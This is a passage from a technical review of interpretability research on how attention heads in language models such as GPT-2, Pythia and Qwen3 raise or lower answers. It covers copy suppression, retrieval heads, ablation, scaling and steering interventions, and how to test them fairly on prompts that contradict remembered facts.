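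This is compatible with additivity, because a choice among three sports presupposes that the answer is a sport. The 98% is also somewhat inflated, since the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Still, the result suggests that a researcher may not need to alter many heads to move an answer from one sport to another. The team also found that the five next most important heads got much of their information from L16H20's output, so altering L16H20 would change their outputs too.

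The evidence for the four mechanisms comes from a small dataset. Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering 10 relations, and kept only facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits. They found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but tested those models only on prompts about sports and countries. None of the prompts contained a false statement, so the results don't show how the same heads behave when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned.

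Splitting by source token also becomes less reliable as prompts get longer, because information moves between tokens before the head reads it. This happens even in short prompts. In Pythia-6.9b, head L26H6 attends only to the relation's tokens, yet it favours "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the athlete's name, the head favoured the same sports for every athlete. Some earlier head had evidently copied facts about the athlete onto the words "plays the sport of". The split shows which tokens a head read its information from, but that information may have originated elsewhere.

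### Heads that lower an answer

Looking only for positive scores would miss the components that push an answer down. The best understood of these is L10H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that worked against the right name in the sentences about Mary and John. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head on ordinary web text and concluded that its main role is to lower the logit of a word that already appears in the prompt and that earlier layers predict will come next.

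One example is the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Components in earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared, and they add to the residual stream a vector that points along the unembedding vector of "love". Head L10H7 then attends from "and" to the earlier "love" and turns what it reads there into a vector that points away from that unembedding vector. This lowers the logit of "love" and makes "war" more likely.

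An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector from each position it can attend to. To test the attention step, the researchers gave L10H7 an artificial query made from a single token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting only that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the token's own key was the best match.

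They tested the suppression step by calculating how every logit would change if the head attended to one token alone. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text the figure was 78.24%, counting only cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token. The head often lowers the logits of related words too. When it attends to "prisons", for instance, it also suppresses "prison".

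These tests show that L10H7 can suppress copying, but not how much of its behaviour this accounts for. To estimate that, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does:

1. At each position, they ranked all tokens by how strongly the model was predicting them when L10H7 ran, and kept the head's output only from source tokens in the top 5%. They replaced the rest with averages.
2. From each remaining source token, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit.
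3. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical.
4. They compared this with the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with an average.

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the whole contribution replaced)

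The result was 76.9%, meaning that limiting the head to copy suppression disturbed the model's predictions only 23.1% as much as removing the head did.

This number depends a lot on the test. The same procedure explained more than 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a score above 50% is not unusual, though L10H7 scored highest. When the researchers measured the change in the model's loss, copy suppression accounted for 82% of the net change but only 45% of the absolute change, in which improvements and deteriorations don't cancel. In a stricter experiment, they recalculated the head's attention using only the predicted tokens' unembedding directions. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after they allowed for related words and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Copy suppression seems to be the head's main role, but what triggers its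 attention is only partly understood.

Through this mechanism, a head can get a negative score by lowering a correct answer that earlier heads copied from the prompt. L10H7 does this in the sentences about Mary and John, where it lowers the right name rather than calculating the wrong one. On the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", a head of this type would lower "London" and get a positive score for the remembered answer, even if its weights contained no information about Poland. If the prompt had correctly given "Warsaw", the same head would lower "Warsaw". This fits the finding by Ortu and colleagues that the heads favouring the remembered answer in GPT-2 small work mainly by lowering the stated one. The label "memory head" therefore describes the sign of such a head's score on those prompts, and strengthening the head would probably reduce the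 model's use of true statements as well as false ones.

It is less clear why models learn such heads. Wang and colleagues speculated that they limit overconfidence, and one ablation gives this some support: removing L10H7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from an overconfident model into an underconfident one. But McDougall and colleagues point out that the effect on confidence could be a by-product of suppressing naive copying. The head improves predictions on average, although it harms individual predictions almost as often as it helps them.

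In a later version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) also found copy suppression heads outside GPT-2, in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters and in Llama-2 7B and 13B. Individual Llama heads had much smaller direct scores, perhaps because larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. On the sentences with two names, the Llama models showed no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it. A researcher steering a recent model may therefore not find one dominant head like L10H7.

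### Scoring heads on long prompts

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (July 2026), Gema, Alex and Minervini apply the split by source token to much longer prompts. They look for the heads that retrieve an answer from a passage, called the needle, in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Their test questions come from NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the needle share few words. For example, the needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to France.

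Earlier methods credit a head when the token it attends to most is inside the needle and is also the token the model produces next. This works for literal copying, but it misses a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the logit of "Yuki". Under this rule, the top head scored 0.97 on a literal retrieval test and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

Gema and colleagues instead calculate how much the head adds to the answer's logit from each token, using the formula above without the division by σ. They add up the contributions from the needle and subtract what a stretch of the same length contributes on average elsewhere in the text:

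score = (sum over the needle) − (needle length / length of the rest) × (sum over the rest)

In the paper's example, a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. The score is therefore 4.7 − (12/2,988) × 58.3, or about 4.5. The subtraction removes support that a head gives the answer regardless of where it attends, such as a general preference for common words. The score compares how much two parts of the text contribute to one answer's logit, whereas a logit difference compares the logits of two answers.

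The researchers used this method to rank the attention heads of six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They then disabled the top heads by replacing each one's query vector with an average, so that its attention no longer depended on the particular query. On 800 new NoLiMa questions, they measured the overlap between the model's reply and the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

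For Qwen3-8B, the overlap was 0.401 with all heads working. Disabling the top 5 heads reduced it to 0.321, and disabling the top 50 reduced it to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the older matching rule reduced it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. In four of the other models, disabling 50 heads also brought the overlap close to zero, while in Qwen3-32B it remained about 0.1. The modest effect of disabling the first five heads would be expected if many heads add to the same logit.

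The same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B also mattered on two benchmarks that the researchers had not used to choose them. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where it has to keep track of an object through a story. The new scores had a less consistent advantage over the older rule here. Across the six models and two benchmarks, the heads chosen with the new scores were the most damaging in 6 of 12 cases, and on MuSiQue the older rule did better for both Gemma models and OLMo.

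With the same heads disabled, the models could still answer from memory, staying near their normal accuracy on questions about which country a city belongs to, on 100 popular general-knowledge questions and on simple arithmetic. Reading an answer from the prompt and recalling one from training therefore depend on partly separate heads, which is encouraging for steering. However, none of these tests used a passage that contradicted the model's memory, and a model that can no longer use a passage won't necessarily give the remembered answer instead.

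Disabling heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower it, so one might object that the result is circular. To check this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, whose contributions to the answer they attribute mainly to text outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. The control isn't perfect, because a head that reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit, as a copy-suppressing head might, also gets a negative score. Disabling such a head could help the model.

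A second control measured the benefit of scoring a head's output as well as its attention. It kept the comparison between the needle and the rest of the text but used only attention weights. Disabling the heads chosen by the full score did more damage in three of the six models, and the two methods were about equal in two others. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 heads chosen by attention alone did more damage, reducing the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the full score.

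The ranking is more trustworthy for groups of heads than for single heads. The researchers also tested heads one at a time on two of the models. They copied a head's activation from a run with the needle into a run without it, then measured the change in the logit difference between the right answer and its strongest rival. Only 2 of the top 10 heads on this test were also in the top 10 by direct contribution in Qwen3-8B, and only 3 in Gemma-3-12B.

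## Turning a score into an intervention

A direct score describes an unaltered run, whereas steering requires an intervention. In their survey of the field, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers use some of the same operations for diagnosis and steering. For example, setting a head's output to zero can test whether the head matters or stop it from affecting the answer.

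### Scaling a component's output

The simplest operation multiplies the vector c that a component adds to the residual stream by the scaling factor:

c → αc

Multiplying an attention head's output by α leaves its attention weights unchanged, so the head still draws on the same tokens in the same proportions. If a head added 1.8 to the logit of "Warsaw", it subtracts 1.8 when α is −1.

Yu and colleagues instead multiply the head's value vectors (the V xⱼ in the formula for a head's output). This has the same effect as scaling the output, which is a weighted sum of those vectors. The choice of token positions matters more. Scaling a head only at the last position changes what it contributes to the next-token prediction, while scaling it at every position also changes the vectors at earlier tokens, which later heads may use.

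The direct score predicts the result. If the component has a direct score of s and nothing else in the final sum changes, then, leaving the bias term aside,

new logit difference = d · (x − c + αc) / σ = old logit difference + (α − 1)s

Removing the component subtracts s, reversing it subtracts 2s, and doubling it adds s. If a researcher scales several components at once, the predicted changes add up. Setting the new logit difference to zero gives the value of α at which the two answers tie:

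α at the tie = 1 − (old logit difference) / s

In the worked example, "Warsaw" leads "London" by 0.3 and head A has a score of +1.6. Halving head A's output lowers the total by 0.8, from +0.3 to −0.5, so "London" leads by about 62 to 38. The two tie at α = 1 − 0.3/1.6 = 0.8125, and any smaller α puts "London" ahead.

| Component | Direct score | α at the tie | "London" leads when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
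| Head A | +1.6 | 0.81 | lower |
| Head B | −1.7 | 1.18 | higher |
| Head C | +0.7 | 0.57 | lower |
| MLP | −0.3 | 2.00 | higher |

These changes are small because the two cities start with nearly equal logits. In the earlier example, where the lead is 3 logits and the head contributes 1 of them, the two answers would tie at α = −2.

### Changing attention weights

A more selective operation multiplies the weight that a head at position i gives to one token j:

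Aᵢⱼ → αAᵢⱼ

Ortu and colleagues multiply a head's attention weight on token j by α after the softmax, so the head's other weights don't change. The predicted change in the logit difference is (α − 1) times token j's contribution to the head's direct score. In a normal run the weights always add up to 1, but after this change they don't. If a head gives "London" a weight of 0.5, an α of 5 raises that weight to 2.5 and the total to 3.

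More attention to a word can make the model less likely to produce it. In GPT-2 small, Ortu and colleagues increased the attention that two copy-suppressing heads, including L10H7, gave to the stated answer. This strengthens the suppression and so favours the remembered answer.

The alternative is to intervene before the softmax, by adding a number b to the raw attention scores of the chosen tokens. *COMPASS* (2025), a system for reducing false statements by language models, does this at the last position for tokens in the supplied text. The addition multiplies those tokens' unnormalised weights by e^b, and the softmax then rescales all the weights so that they still add up to 1. If the chosen tokens had a combined weight of p, their new weight is

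p′ = e^b p / (1 − p + e^b p)

For example, with p = 0.1 and b = 2.3, e^b is about 10. The chosen tokens' weight rises to 0.53, and the weight of all other tokens falls from 0.90 to 0.47. Multiplying the chosen tokens' weight by 10 after the softmax would instead raise it to 1.0 and leave the others at 0.90. The proportions are the same either way, so the head's output has the same direction, but it is 1.9 times as long when the researcher intervenes after the softmax.

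Because raising attention before the softmax takes weight away from other tokens, its effect also depends on what those tokens contributed. Let u be the average contribution to the logit difference per unit of attention on the chosen tokens, and v the same average for the others. The predicted change is then

(p′ − p) × (u − v)

This operation has a natural limit, because p′ can't exceed 1. It also can't reverse a head, since the weights stay positive.

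### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output with something that doesn't depend on the current prompt. The three common versions are

zero ablation: c → 0

mean ablation: c → average of c over a set of prompts

resample ablation: c → the value of c on another prompt

Zero ablation is the same as scaling with α = 0, so the predicted change is −s. For the other two, the predicted change is the replacement's direct score minus s. If head A's average output over many prompts about capitals had a score of +0.2, mean ablation would change the total by −1.4, whereas zero ablation would change it by −1.6.

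*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation remove information that varies across the prompts and keep what is constant. This is useful for steering between two capitals. If a relation head raises the logits of all capitals, mean ablation over other prompts about capitals would keep most of that boost, while zero ablation would remove it. The prompts used for the average therefore determine what mean ablation removes.

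Zero may also be an unusual output for a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero ablation typically gives a network activations unlike those it had in training, unless its training included randomly skipping layers. Resample ablation always uses an output that the component has produced. Averaging its effects over many replacements can give a different result from mean ablation, which measures the effect of a single average replacement.

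Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation harms a model's predictions. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, for the median component of GPT-2 small, this replacement did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the inserted value, so a large effect from removing a head is weak evidence that the head carried the relevant fact.

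### Adding the difference between unembedding vectors

A researcher can also push the residual stream directly toward one answer without choosing any component:

x → x + kd

Here k is a number and d is again the unembedding vector of "Warsaw" minus that of "London". Adding kd at the end of the network changes the logit difference by k|d|²/σ, where |d|² is the dot product of d with itself. In the worked example, |d|² is 5, so k = −0.1 changes the total from +0.3 to −0.2. This lowers the logit of "Warsaw" by 0.4 and raises that of "London" by 0.1. It also lowers the logit of "the" by 0.2, because the unembedding vector of "the" has a positive dot product with d.

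Unlike scaling a head's output, adding a fixed vector makes the same change whatever the model has computed. At the last layer this amounts to editing the output, so its success would not show how the model recalls facts. It is still a useful baseline, because scaling a carefully chosen head should have some advantage over it, such as fewer side effects.

In earlier layers, d is no longer the most efficient direction, because later layers transform whatever the researcher adds. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the gradient of the logit difference, the direction in which a small change to the vector raises the difference fastest. The paper averages this gradient over training prompts and uses it as a baseline.

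### Where the prediction breaks down

The formula with (α − 1)s is closely related to the first-order approximation in calculus, which multiplies a small change by the gradient. A gradient taken through the whole network includes the first-order effect of changes in later layers. The direct score omits this effect, so it predicts the result of an intervention only if the later layers' outputs and σ stay the same.

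Later layers usually react to a change in a head's output, for example by compensating for a missing component (self-repair). The assumption that they don't is most plausible for heads in the last layer, where little computation remains. It becomes less plausible as α moves away from 1. Each later layer normalises the residual stream before using it, so a greatly enlarged output shrinks everything else the layer receives. The nonlinear functions in the MLP layers may also respond differently than they would to a small change.

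To see the effect of σ, suppose the model in the worked example divides the final vector by its length relative to the original length. At α = 0.5 for head A, the logit difference is −0.53, close to the predicted −0.5. At α = −10, the prediction is −17.3 but the result is only −5.4, because the final vector is more than three times its original length. The tie stays at α = 0.8125 because, leaving the bias term aside, σ affects only the size of the lead. The tie can move only if the outputs of later layers change in response to the intervention.

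Even if the predicted logit difference is correct, the model may not give the intended answer. Suppose that "Paris" has the unembedding vector (0, 0, 1.5), so its logit is 3.45, behind both "Warsaw" at 4.1 and "London" at 3.8. Reversing head A lowers "Warsaw" to 0.5 and "London" to 3.4. The logit difference is now −2.9, which puts "London" well ahead of "Warsaw", but the model answers "Paris" because its logit is still 3.45.

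### Learning the multipliers

Instead of choosing heads by their scores, researchers can train the multipliers to produce the result they want. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, did this for whole attention layers and MLP layers at each token position. Each location gets a learned number a, and the intervention is

c → (1 + βa)c

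The scaling factor α is therefore 1 + βa, with the same β used at every location. Setting β to 1 should make the right answer win, setting it to −1 should make the wrong answer win, and setting it to 0 leaves the model unchanged. A location with a = 0.4 has a scaling factor of 1.4 when β is 1 and 0.6 when β is −1.

Training maximises a sum of three terms:

objective = effectiveness + λ₁ × faithfulness + λ₂ × minimality

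effectiveness = −average of [max(0, m − D₊) + max(0, m + D₋)]

faithfulness = −average of [KL(P₊ ‖ P) + KL(P₋ ‖ P)]

minimality = −sum of |a| over all locations

D₊ and D₋ are the logit differences between the right and the wrong answer when β is 1 and −1. The effectiveness term reaches its maximum of zero when the right answer leads by at least m at β = 1 and trails by at least m at β = −1. P is the model's probability distribution over the next token without intervention, P₊ and P₋ are the distributions under the two interventions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the second and third terms.

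The faithfulness term is meant to keep the probabilities of other tokens unchanged, but the divergence covers the whole vocabulary, including the two answers, so it penalises the intended change as well as side effects. The minimality term pushes most of the learned numbers toward zero.

Stoehr and colleagues tested this on prompts that state a false capital, in the format Yu and colleagues used, and on sentences like the one about Mary and John. All prompts for a task had the same number of tokens, and every answer was a single token. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters.

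The researchers also trained steering vectors with the same objective, adding a learned vector at each location instead of applying a multiplier. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one location per layer and position, the vectors require 1,459,200 learned numbers and the multipliers require 912. In GPT-2 small, the researchers trained both methods with many settings of m, λ₁ and λ₂ and kept the results with the best trade-offs. Each method supplied about half of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and faithfulness, but multipliers supplied about 85% of those between effectiveness and minimality. Part of this advantage comes from measuring minimality by the number of learned numbers, so a single vector in GPT-2 small can count as 768 changes while a multiplier counts as one.

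The performance gap between the two methods was larger in a test with one fixed group of settings. The table gives the effectiveness score for m = 0 on prompts about capitals. A score of 0 means that the intervention always produced the intended order, and −1 means that it fell short by an average of 1 logit, summed over both directions.

| Prompts | Multipliers | Steering vectors | Multipliers that depend on the activation |
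|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | −0.99 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| New, with the same wording | −1.57 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Different wording | −2.66 | −2.16 | −2.10 |

The last column shows a variant that calculates each multiplier from the direction of the activation, so it also works on prompts of other lengths. Fixed multipliers were the least effective in every row. All three methods did much worse when the wording changed, even though the task and the prompt length stayed the same.

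Stoehr and colleagues also used direct scores in place of the learned numbers, but direct scores failed to steer the model on the capital prompt they tried and on a second prompt. The first-order prediction implies that they should have worked. A component with a score of s would change the logit difference by βs × s, so the total change would be β times the sum of the squared scores, which always has the same sign as β. In the worked example, that is a change of 6.03 in the intended direction. Scores from activation patching, which measures the effect of replacing a component's output, did steer the model, as did scores from a gradient-based approximation of activation patching.

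One likely reason is that the direct scores were much larger than the learned multipliers. A score of 5 would multiply an output by 6 or by −4. Another is that the researchers scored components at every token position. A component's output at the word "London" isn't part of the final sum at the last position, so its dot product with d is not a contribution to the logit difference. When they restricted the comparison to the last position in Pythia-1.4b, direct scores and learned multipliers highlighted many of the same heads. Direct scores therefore seem more useful for choosing components than for setting α.

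### Making a model answer from a passage

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, applied similar operations to more realistic questions about a passage, mainly in Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. They had Llama-3-70B write a passage for each of 1,000 factual questions, then made two versions of each passage. To get the model to answer from the passage, they replaced the right answer with a similar wrong one, such as "Africa" for "Antarctica" in a passage about the mountain Vinson Massif. To get it to answer from memory, they replaced the right answer with a dash.

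To find the important components, they replaced one component's output with its output from a run on an unrelated passage and question, restored all later components to their original values, and measured the probability of the original answer. Like a direct score, this isolates the component's direct effect, but it does so by intervening on the model. Patching about 10 heads together was enough to make the model's answer from the passage very unlikely. For answers from memory, it took more than 30 heads, and the MLP layers mattered more consistently.

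The researchers then tried to make the models use the passage on questions they normally answered from memory. One method increased attention to the planted answer in all heads of the three attention layers that mattered most for using the passage. The models then gave the passage's answer on 92% of the questions. When the researchers instead ablated the MLP layers that mattered most for answering from memory, the models gave the passage's answer on 68%.

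The attention change was very strong because it multiplied the highest raw attention score in the passage by 10 before the softmax. For example, a raw score of 1 becomes 10, which makes the token's unnormalised weight about 8,000 times larger. Multiplying a negative raw score by 10 would reduce the attention, so this method differs from adding a number, as *COMPASS* does.

The paper describes the MLP ablation in two ways. The main text describes replacing the MLP outputs with averages, while the appendix describes setting them to zero only on their direct path to the logits and keeping the other components at their original values. The appendix version satisfies the assumption that later layers don't react, so it tests the MLPs' direct contributions, not the full effect of disabling them.

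The planted answer in these passages was a dash, which is not a plausible answer to any of the questions. The 92% shows that extra attention can make a model copy from a passage it would otherwise ignore, but not how well the method would steer it between two plausible places. Basu and colleagues also chose the factor of 10 because it gave the best steering result, and don't report using a separate set of questions to choose it.

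For ordinary question-answering datasets, they took the passage sentence that received the most attention from one selected head and added it to the prompt as a hint. This improved accuracy by up to 9% without altering any activations.

### Testing an intervention fairly

Zhang and colleagues note that the field has no standard way of evaluating methods for locating important components. A sound protocol starts with three separate sets of prompts, one each for choosing the components, choosing α, and measuring the result. Trying 20 values of α for each head in Pythia-1.4b gives 7,680 combinations, and the best of these will score well partly by chance. Yu and colleagues chose both the head and α on the same 200 examples, and the proportion of invalid answers rose when they moved to a dataset with other kinds of facts.

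It is better to reserve whole countries and cities for the final test than to divide prompts about capitals randomly, because a random split could put the same country or city in all three sets. Gao and colleagues did the equivalent with questions about social behaviour by keeping all items about the same setting and behaviour in one set. They also fixed the direction, layer, position and strength before testing. The final test should also include at least one new wording, because the methods in the table above did much worse when the wording changed.

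The set of questions used to choose components doesn't always need to be large. In Llama-3-8B, Basu and colleagues found almost the same components with 200 questions as with 1,000.

#### Random components

Altering any group of components may harm the model, so the chosen group needs to be compared with others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared their chosen groups with random ones that had the same number of heads and MLP layers. They chose components using 1,000 examples per task and measured accuracy on 200 others, across six tasks and five models. For most tasks, ablating the chosen components lowered accuracy more than ablating the random ones.

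But ablating components chosen for other tasks did almost as much harm as ablating those chosen for the task itself. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. For individual MLP neurons, the gap was much larger, at 29.4 and 26.8 points. Many of the shared components were MLP layers, so a small group of attention heads might be more specific. Still, it makes sense to scale heads chosen for an unrelated task as a second control, and to check whether the heads chosen for capitals also affect unrelated tasks.

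#### Random directions

The usual control for an intervention that adds a vector is a random vector of the same length. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue against matching length, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They instead adjusted each vector's strength until all the vectors changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11.

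In one test, a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's false claims had an average effect of 4.23, larger than that of any of 320 random directions. This test is fairly easy to pass, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to the steering vector. The result shows that the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model by that amount, but it doesn't show that the vector represents the intended concept.

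In a harder comparison, the researchers rebuilt the vector from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping the positive and negative example in some pairs. Of 320 such vectors, 4 had a larger effect than the original, so the result no longer met their significance threshold of 0.01. However, all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, so failing this test doesn't prove that the original lacks a specific effect. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the control vectors align with the vector being tested.

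The number of controls also matters. With 100 random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.03 after correcting for three comparisons, so the test could never reach 0.01. Reversing the vector is a simple additional check. In this experiment, it changed the effect from +4.23 to −3.90.

#### Answers and their meanings

A steering vector can favour a particular label instead of the intended meaning. Gao and colleagues built vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected", then gave the letters new meanings. With the original letters, steering raised the logarithmic score of the intended answer by an average of 4.63 relative to its alternative. Under the other five assignments, steering still shifted scores toward the originally favoured letter by between 3.00 and 4.13, but the shift toward the intended meaning ranged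 from −0.97 to 2.18. On another dataset of social judgements, however, the vectors mostly followed the meaning.

A similar error is possible with capitals, because a head that always raises the logit for "Warsaw" would look like a memory head on the Poland prompt. Pairing each prompt with one that swaps the two cities' roles, as for the bias term, would reveal the error.

#### Answers that are neither candidate

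For every α, the results should report how often the model gives the remembered answer, the stated answer, or some other answer. Suppose an intervention reduces the share of remembered answers from 60% to 10%. If the share of stated answers rises from 30% to 80%, the model has switched from one source to the other. If the share of stated answers stays at 30%, the share of other answers has risen from 10% to 60%, and the intervention has mainly damaged the model's ability to answer. Researchers need to examine the text the model generates to tell these cases apart.

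## Experiments that steer between a remembered and a stated answer

Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, used direct scores to find attention heads that matter when a prompt contains a false statement and altered those heads to change the answer. Yu and colleagues got a model to repeat the false statement in most cases, but could do little to make it give the remembered answer more often. Ortu and colleagues had their largest effect in the other direction, raising the share of remembered answers from 4% to 50%. A replication from July 2025, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether this increase came from better recall.

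### Scaling one head on questions about capitals

Yu and colleagues gave Pythia-1.4b all 62,992 of their prompts about capitals and let it write a full sentence in reply to each. Without any intervention, 43% of the replies contained the remembered capital and 26% the stated one, so about 31% contained neither.

The outcome depended on how common the names were in the Pile, the 210 million documents Pythia was trained on. The model gave the remembered capital more often for common countries, and it repeated the stated city less often when that city was common. It was therefore more likely to repeat a false statement naming Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, than one naming Beijing. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated this part of the study on 31 models, but not the experiments on attention heads. The country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of the models,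 but it had none in Qwen3-32B, the largest.

To find heads to alter, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts that the model had answered with the remembered capital and 100 that it had answered with the stated one. They calculated every head's direct score and listed the heads that consistently favoured one answer. They then tried a range of scaling factors on each listed head, and kept the memory head and the context head that changed the most answers in the intended direction. They chose head 7 of layer 15 (L15H7) as the memory head, but this choice depended on the sample. With another set of prompts, they found that L11H11 had a similar effect.

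Across the whole dataset, multiplying L15H7 by −0.7 raised the share of stated answers from 26% to 86.2% (the paper's abstract gives 88%) and cut the share of remembered answers from 43% to 4%. The 200 prompts used to choose the head and α make up only 0.3% of the dataset, too few to explain the result. After the intervention, it no longer mattered how common the country or the stated city was.

The other interventions had much smaller effects. Strengthening the context head raised the share of stated answers by about 12 percentage points, and the model still tended not to give the stated answer when it was a common city name. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%, and reversing the context head gave a similarly small gain.

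Part of this asymmetry may come from the size of the changes. The paper's appendix gives a factor of 1.5 for strengthening the memory head. This adds half of the head's direct score to the logit difference, whereas a factor of −0.7 subtracts 1.7 times the score, according to the first-order formula. But the researchers chose the factors by their effect on the 200 prompts, so larger ones presumably did no better. They suggest that remembered answers also depend on the MLP layers, in which case tuning attention alone would not be enough.

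#### A change in how the model answers

Reversing L15H7 also increased the number of replies that began with "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 (13%) to 57,440 (91%). Of those 57,440 replies, 92% went on to name the stated city, and they account for about 97% of all the stated answers. When the model gave the stated city, then, it nearly always did so by repeating the first sentence of the prompt.

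The researchers used the direct scores to find a powerful head, but comparing the logits of two cities at the colon couldn't show this change in how the replies begin.

Some of the gain also came from replies that had originally contained neither city. Of these, 77% just repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". According to the paper, the intervention turned 83% of those repetitions into remembered answers. This is probably an error for "stated answers", because the converted replies would make up about 20% of the dataset, and only 4% of replies contained the remembered capital afterwards. If so, they account for about a third of the 60-point gain.

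#### Geography and other facts

To see what L15H7 can add to the residual stream, Yu and colleagues multiplied its value and output matrices and applied singular value decomposition. This breaks a matrix into directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix writes along each one. For each direction, they used the unembedding matrix to list the ten tokens it promotes most.

Many of the lists were geographical. One included "Italian", "Giovanni", "pasta" and "Naples", and another included "Greek", "Athens" and "Greece". The context head's lists had no clear theme. This evidence is loose, since some of L15H7's lists were mostly pairs of letters such as "WA" and "WS". L11H11 changed answers about as effectively but was much harder to interpret from its lists, so a head can be effective without having a recognisable subject.

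If L15H7 mainly writes geographical words, reversing it should work less well on other kinds of facts. The researchers tested this on CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled to study fact editing. In one prompt, the statement that Google developed the Apple A5 chip is followed by a reworded version for the model to complete. With the same heads and scaling factors, the shares of remembered and stated answers both fell, and the share of invalid answers rose. But the new prompts were also worded differently, so the change of subject may not be the only reason for the failure.

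Changing the prompt can have as large an effect as reversing a head. In Pythia-2.8b, Fouilhé and colleagues raised the share of stated answers from 29% to 93% by inserting 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Qwen3-14B, they raised the share of remembered answers from 0% to 95% by replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". Someone who wants a particular answer should therefore compare any intervention on heads with simply changing the prompt.

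### Multiplying attention to the stated answer

Ortu and colleagues built their 10,000 "Redefine" prompts, such as the one about Google and the iPhone, from CounterFact, and looked only at the next token. In GPT-2 small, several heads in layers 7, 9 and 10 increased the stated answer's lead over the remembered one. But heads L10H7 and L11H10 supplied 33% and 37% of all the contributions that reduced this lead.

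L10H7 and L11H10 both attended mainly to the stated answer, "Google", and lowered its logit by an average of 1.13 and 1.05, respectively. No other head lowered it as much. Neither head promoted the remembered answer, "Apple", and both contributed less to its logit than the average head in their layers. This fits McDougall and colleagues' earlier identification of both as copy suppression heads. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of remembered answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

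They then did the opposite and multiplied the attention weight from the last position to the stated answer in each of the two heads. Of the four factors they tried (2, 5, 10 and 100), 5 worked best, raising the share of remembered answers from 4% to 50%. This changed only 2 of the model's 33,264 attention weights. In Pythia-6.9B, the same operation on three weights, in L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, raised the share from 30% to 50%. They chose the factor by its success on this task, but with four options and 10,000 prompts, this can hardly have inflated the result much.

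The effects of the two GPT-2 heads probably aren't additive. McDougall and colleagues explain that once L10H7 has suppressed a word, the model predicts it less strongly, so L11H10 suppresses it less.

This worked much better than strengthening the memory head in Pythia-1.4b. To explain the difference, Ortu and colleagues point to their wider range of topics, the wording of their prompts and their more selective intervention. GPT-2 also had more room for improvement, since it started at 4% and Pythia-1.4b at 43%.

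A filtering error in the dataset affects what "remembered" means here. Ortu and colleagues report keeping only facts that the model completes correctly when there is no false statement. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, a second replication from 2025, found that the right answer was GPT-2's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B's for 9,137. The effect persisted on 6,098 properly filtered prompts, where the same intervention raised GPT-2's share of remembered answers from 5% to 46%, counting only the prompts where the model gave one of the two answers.

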